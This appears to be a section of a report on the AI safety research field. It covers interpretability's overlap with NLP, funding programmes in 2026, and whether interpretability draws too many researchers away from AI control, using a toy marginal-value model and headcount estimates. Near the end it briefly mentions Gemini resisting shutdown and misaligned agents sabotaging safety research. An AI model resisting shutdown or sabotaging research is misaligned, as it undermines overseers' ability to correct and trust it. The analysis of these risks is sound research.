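Collaboration also complicates independent replication. In 2025 Anthropic, DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode wrote a joint post on circuit tracing. According to Lin, Anthropic spent significant time helping other organisations implement its method correctly, and four teams divided the work of building and testing eleven kinds of transcoder. This saved effort and probably prevented mistakes. But replication requires duplicate work, and the organisations best equipped to check one another's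 results on circuits had produced some of them together.

### Two research traditions

The safety community did not read some of the academic work on language models that predated its own interest in them. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to a cultural divide. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), many of them trained in computational linguistics, had held a popular workshop on interpretability since 2018, and the field's main conference added a track for the subject in 2020.

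Many members of the mechanistic community came from outside NLP. Until mid-2023, the community mostly shared its results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the wider safety community opposed publication, fearing it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know the mechanistic community was growing. Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often learned from guides whose reading lists on language models began in 2021 or 2022.

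Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to a paper from that year, but two groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Misplaced credit does little damage to the science, but overlooking a known source of error can do more. Researchers probably made this kind of oversight in their work on probing.

In 2018 and 2019 NLP researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and stricter probes. Autoencoder researchers later ran into a similar problem, and in 2026 Korznikov's group was still urging developers to compare their autoencoders with partly random ones. The probing papers had already warned of this kind of problem, but nobody has shown that developers would have made the comparison sooner if they had read them.

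The complaints also extend beyond mechanistic interpretability narrowly defined. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the NLP workshop, wrote that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's representations ignored about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. Hendrycks is himself a critic of mechanistic interpretability, so the divide here was between AI safety and NLP.

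The amount of repeated work is less well documented than the dates and venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe rely largely on social media posts by NLP researchers, who had reason to resent being neglected. They also assign papers to a community by the lead authors' background, so some of the difference they describe between communities comes from that definition.

The communities have since moved closer. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and many NLP researchers adopted the name. Mechanistic researchers began submitting papers to the main machine learning conferences, though less often to specialised NLP venues. In 2026 Saphra and Wiegreffe co-wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* with a group that included Barez and a researcher at Google DeepMind.

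### Access and funding in 2026

Public funding for access to computing and data grew in 2026, mostly in the United States. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes NDIF as using both the national programme that gives researchers computing time and the DeltaAI supercomputer. NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional centres that will give researchers more compute and data. This programme covers all of science, so it is unknown how much of the money will reach interpretability.

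The most relevant new programme is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced in June with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) offers university researchers "access to frontier-scale compute and models" and sets out 15 research challenges, five of them on interpretability. One is to produce causal explanations that let operators predict how a model will behave under stress. Another is to trace, without access to the model's internals, a failure that develops over a long series of interactions.

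AI Forge partly follows the argument that universities should do what companies neglect. DARPA says the challenges are underfunded because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. But it also wants to make them attractive enough for frontier companies to invest in later, and it drew on a January workshop with eight of those companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA listed no universities among the participants. The funding may therefore give academics better models to study while narrowing their choice of topic, and projects that depend on a company's model are not fully independent of that company.

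It is too early to say what access researchers will receive. DARPA planned to launch a forum in the summer, administered by a non-profit, to fund and manage the projects. By late August, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the programme's page for universities, listed the first application cycle as closed and gave no date for the next. "Access to models" could mean access to their weights or only the ability to send them prompts. Researchers need the weights, or a service like NDIF that exposes activations, to test a laboratory's claims about its model's internals.

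## Whether interpretability takes too much of the AI safety workforce

Interpretability grants fund people who might otherwise have worked on another part of AI safety. Some critics think too many safety researchers now choose interpretability, and that one more would do more good in another area. Someone can accept this and still think interpretability research is valuable, because the claim is about the next researcher, not the hundreds already working on it.

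### How a valuable field can have too many people

The first researchers in a field usually take the most promising problems, so later ones add less. A made-up example shows what follows. Suppose that $n$ researchers produce value $V(n)$, and that one more adds about $V'(n)$:

$$V(n) = a\sqrt{n}, \qquad V'(n) = \frac{a}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

Interpretability has $a = 10$ and 400 researchers. AI control, which designs safeguards that should work even if a model tries to defeat them, has $a = 6$ and 36 researchers. Interpretability produces 200 units of value and control produces 36, but one more researcher would add 0.25 units in interpretability and 0.5 in control.

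Moving about 80 of these 436 people from interpretability to control would give the best division. Interpretability would still have 320 researchers, nearly three times as many as control, and total value would rise by about 3%. A field can therefore have too many people without much loss of value.

The example assumes that everyone would be equally good at either kind of work. If a researcher would be only a fraction $q$ as productive in control, moving her helps only when $0.5q$ is more than 0.25, so $q$ has to be above one half. A funder has a further problem, because some of the people it turns away from interpretability will leave safety altogether. If a fraction $s$ of them would go into control instead, closing one place in interpretability and opening one in control gains something only if

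$$0.5\,q\,s > 0.25$$

With $q = 0.8$, a researcher choosing between the two fields should pick control, where she would add 0.4 units. But if $s$ is 0.6, the funder should keep the place in interpretability, because it expects only 0.24 units from turning her away.

### What the headcounts show

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates the number of full-time-equivalent researchers for most of the agendas it covers.

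| Agenda | Estimated researchers |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and related methods | 50–100 |
| Monitoring of concepts in activations | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | 10–100 |
| AI control | 5–50 |
| Supervision of strong models by weaker ones | 2–20 |

The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The 14 agendas they list under interpretability add up to between 384 and 934 people. Some researchers, including Nanda, appear under several headings, so the sum may count them more than once. It also includes people whose work many would not call mechanistic, such as tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples.

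Based on the extremes of these ranges, interpretability has between 8 and 190 times as many researchers as control. Reverse engineering alone has at least twice as many. The review also estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on the routine further training that shapes how deployed models answer. Interpretability looks much less dominant if those people count as safety researchers.

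A September 2025 list of technical safety organisations gives a lower figure. It covers about 620 staff, of whom 122, or about a fifth, work at ten organisations classed as interpretability. Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour have 100 staff, and those classed as control have 11. The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then guessed their staff numbers from websites, LinkedIn and publications.

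Each organisation has a single category, so all 40 researchers listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, while none of Google DeepMind's 30 do, even though Nanda's interpretability team works there. One organisation appears twice with different staff numbers. Academics who work on safety without calling it that are mostly missing.

The list is more useful for showing which areas new organisations work in. Of the 15 it lists as founded in 2024, six work on interpretability and employ 57 of the group's 83 staff. About half of those 57 are at Goodfire, which depends on investors, so its growth probably took little money from other safety work.

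In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that the field had grown to a couple of hundred people, which falls between the two estimates. None of these figures is reliable enough to give interpretability's share of the safety workforce, but they all indicate that the field employs several times as many people as control.

There is less evidence about where new researchers and money are going. Nanda also told Wiblin that he takes on about eight scholars every six months through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors. That is about 16 a year, which is within the review's range for the whole field of AI control. But some of his scholars may later do other work, and one mentor's intake is weak evidence about the programme as a whole.

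The *Shallow Review* names the funders of most of the interpretability agendas but gives no amounts. A third of the research challenges in the US government's AI Forge programme concern interpretability, but they may not receive a third of the money.

### The case that the field has too many people

Segerie argued in a 2023 essay that there is nearly always a more direct way than interpretability to reduce a given risk. A commenter who agreed with him said that past interpretability research had helped them understand deep learning, but that money for safety was scarce. For the commenter, the question was therefore what one more hour of interpretability would achieve compared with an hour of other research, and whether interpretability should remain a priority given what researchers had since learned.

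Hendrycks, who doubts the method itself, also criticised how the field grew so large. In a comment on the DeepMind team's December 2025 post, he thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, since most people change direction quietly. He noted that he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. He blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah for the approach's long dominance, and thought its disappointing outcome was entirely foreseeable.

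If Hendrycks is right that people joined the field out of deference, without comparing it with the alternatives, its size is no evidence of its value. He offered no evidence that deference mattered more than other attractions, such as quick experiments and good teaching material. The alternatives he favours include reading and steering patterns of activity across many neurons, and the *Shallow Review* lists both under interpretability. Some of the people he would like to move would therefore still be counted as interpretability researchers.

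Nanda himself thinks interpretability probably has too many people relative to other safety work. He told Wiblin that it is "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning that its puzzles attract clever people whether or not solving them is important. It also has better courses and guides than newer areas such as control. He worried that few people seemed excited about trying to make AI safe directly, for example by finding ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, or by building misalignment detectors that still work after developers train against them.

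His team finds it hard to tell whether the ambitious part of the field is overcrowded, and the headcounts do not settle this because they depend on which work counts as pragmatic. The *Shallow Review* counts 100 to 200 people in reverse engineering and 30 to 60 in pragmatic interpretability, which seems to support the team's call for more pragmatism. Monitoring concepts and steering are also practical uses of model internals, though, and including them raises the pragmatic total to between 100 and 260, which closes the gap.

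Barez and colleagues make the most general version of the argument, that overinvesting in mechanistic interpretability could leave AI systems less safe overall if behavioural safeguards or further training would reduce risk more. They point out that interpretability uses computing power as well as people, since training one kind of transcoder on a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU hours. They also warn that waiting for complete understanding would delay useful products and the feedback that safety researchers get from real use.

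Barez and colleagues want investors to estimate how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the same resources. This is the right comparison, but they do not offer such an estimate. They also expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss. They warn about the balance between safety methods but leave open whether interpretability already takes too large a share.

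### Whether the same people could do something else

One commenter replied to Segerie's side that research effort is not interchangeable. It is easy to fund people to work on a problem but hard to get good work from them if they are not excited by it or never feel they are making progress. Interpretability offers quick feedback and an established way of working, and people trained in machine learning can start easily. The commenter still wanted safety researchers to find the problems that matter and make those easier to get excited about, rather than simply choose whatever is easiest.

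The same commenter agreed that anyone who could do either good interpretability or good conceptual work, such as clarifying what would make an AI system safe, should choose the conceptual work. Another participant called this a false choice, because the best conceptual work usually accompanies experiments.

Nanda agrees that people move between fields less easily than the argument from neglect assumes. He told Wiblin that he would be much less effective in another field, even ignoring what he already knows, because he is motivated by short feedback loops and finds the problems beautiful. He advised people who are roughly indifferent between fields to choose a more neglected one. In the made-up example, this means people should move if their $q$ is high and stay if it is low. The advice is sensible, but newcomers may find it hard to judge their own $q$ before they have tried another field.

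Others defend the field by arguing that interpretability skills carry over to other work. The DeepMind team says the tools, skills and judgement of interpretability researchers are useful for many safety problems. For example, its study of why Gemini resisted shutdown needed only ordinary experimental methods. Interpretability also does not require years of specialised mathematical training. Nanda said he mainly uses linear algebra and basic probability, information theory and optimisation, which are all useful elsewhere in machine learning.

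This defence conflicts with the claim that people are not interchangeable. If interpretability skills carry over well to other safety work, then $q$ is high and little output is lost by moving people to neglected problems. If they carry over badly, more is lost by moving people, but interpretability is also poor preparation for other safety work. A defender could say that people's skills transfer but their enthusiasm does not. In that case a funder might achieve more by making neglected fields more attractive, with better courses and quicker feedback, than by cutting places in interpretability.

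#### People who would not otherwise work on safety

Some interpretability researchers would probably never have chosen another safety field. Many academics in natural language processing were already studying the insides of models before they called this work mechanistic. Counting them as safety researchers overstates interpretability's share of the safety workforce. Cutting their funding would move few of them into AI control, so $s$ is close to zero for them.

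It is harder to estimate $s$ for newcomers who join because they worry about AI. If interpretability had been less prominent, some might have joined another safety field and others might have worked on making models more capable. A programme could learn something about this by asking applicants for their second choice and checking what rejected applicants went on to do.

A related reply is that interpretability is tiny compared with the effort to make AI more capable. The *Shallow Review* estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large laboratories it lists. Nanda thinks a much larger fraction of the field of AI should work on safety, including interpretability. This imbalance is a good reason to recruit from outside safety, but someone choosing between two areas of safety still needs to know which would gain more from one extra researcher.

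### If AI agents do much of the research

The balance between fields could change quickly if AI agents take over much of the work. Nanda told Wiblin that he would not be surprised if AI were already speeding up interpretability more than the development of the most capable models. Coding assistants are better at writing small new programs than at working in a large codebase with thousands of contributors, and much good interpretability work takes place outside the labs' large codebases. His latest group of MATS scholars was notably more productive than earlier ones. He thought language models were the likely reason, but said the scholars might just have been unusually good.

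He also expects computing power to become the main constraint once AI makes thinking and coding abundant. Interpretability needs relatively little of it, because researchers rarely have to train a language model and can reuse expensive tools once somebody has built them. This is compatible with the warning from Barez and colleagues about the cost of building those tools.

If agents speed up interpretability most, people could have more or less reason to work on it, depending on whether agents make researchers more productive or replace them. In the made-up example, suppose that agents do nothing for control but let interpretability produce as much as 1,600 people could. If they do this by making each of its 400 researchers four times as productive, one more researcher would add 0.5 units, the same as in control, and the field would no longer be overstaffed. If they instead do the work of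 1,200 extra researchers, one more person would add only 0.125 units, a quarter of the value of joining control, and the field would still be overstaffed.

Measured results so far fit the first case better, because agents still use evidence poorly. On AuditBench they often failed to follow up on a clue, and one agent that Bai and colleagues checked endorsed a circuit that did not work. People who can tell a good explanation from a bad one would be more valuable in a field full of such agents, at least until the agents can do this themselves.

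Automation may also make it easier for researchers to switch fields. Nanda thinks language models help newcomers to a field more than experts, because the models are good at explaining things. If so, a researcher could learn enough about AI control to contribute sooner, which would weaken the argument for leaving people in their current fields. But language models would also make interpretability easier to enter, and it was already the easier field to join.

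Misaligned agents might also sabotage safety research. Nanda thinks the danger is greater where success is a matter of judgement. He considers interpretability to be at moderate risk because it has experiments, but interpreting them takes judgement. He hopes that researchers can establish early that their agents are not sabotaging the work, perhaps with control methods that don't use interpretability. They could then use those agents to develop better safeguards for the next generation. If automated interpretability depends on control in this way, some of the people who want it to succeed should work on control first.
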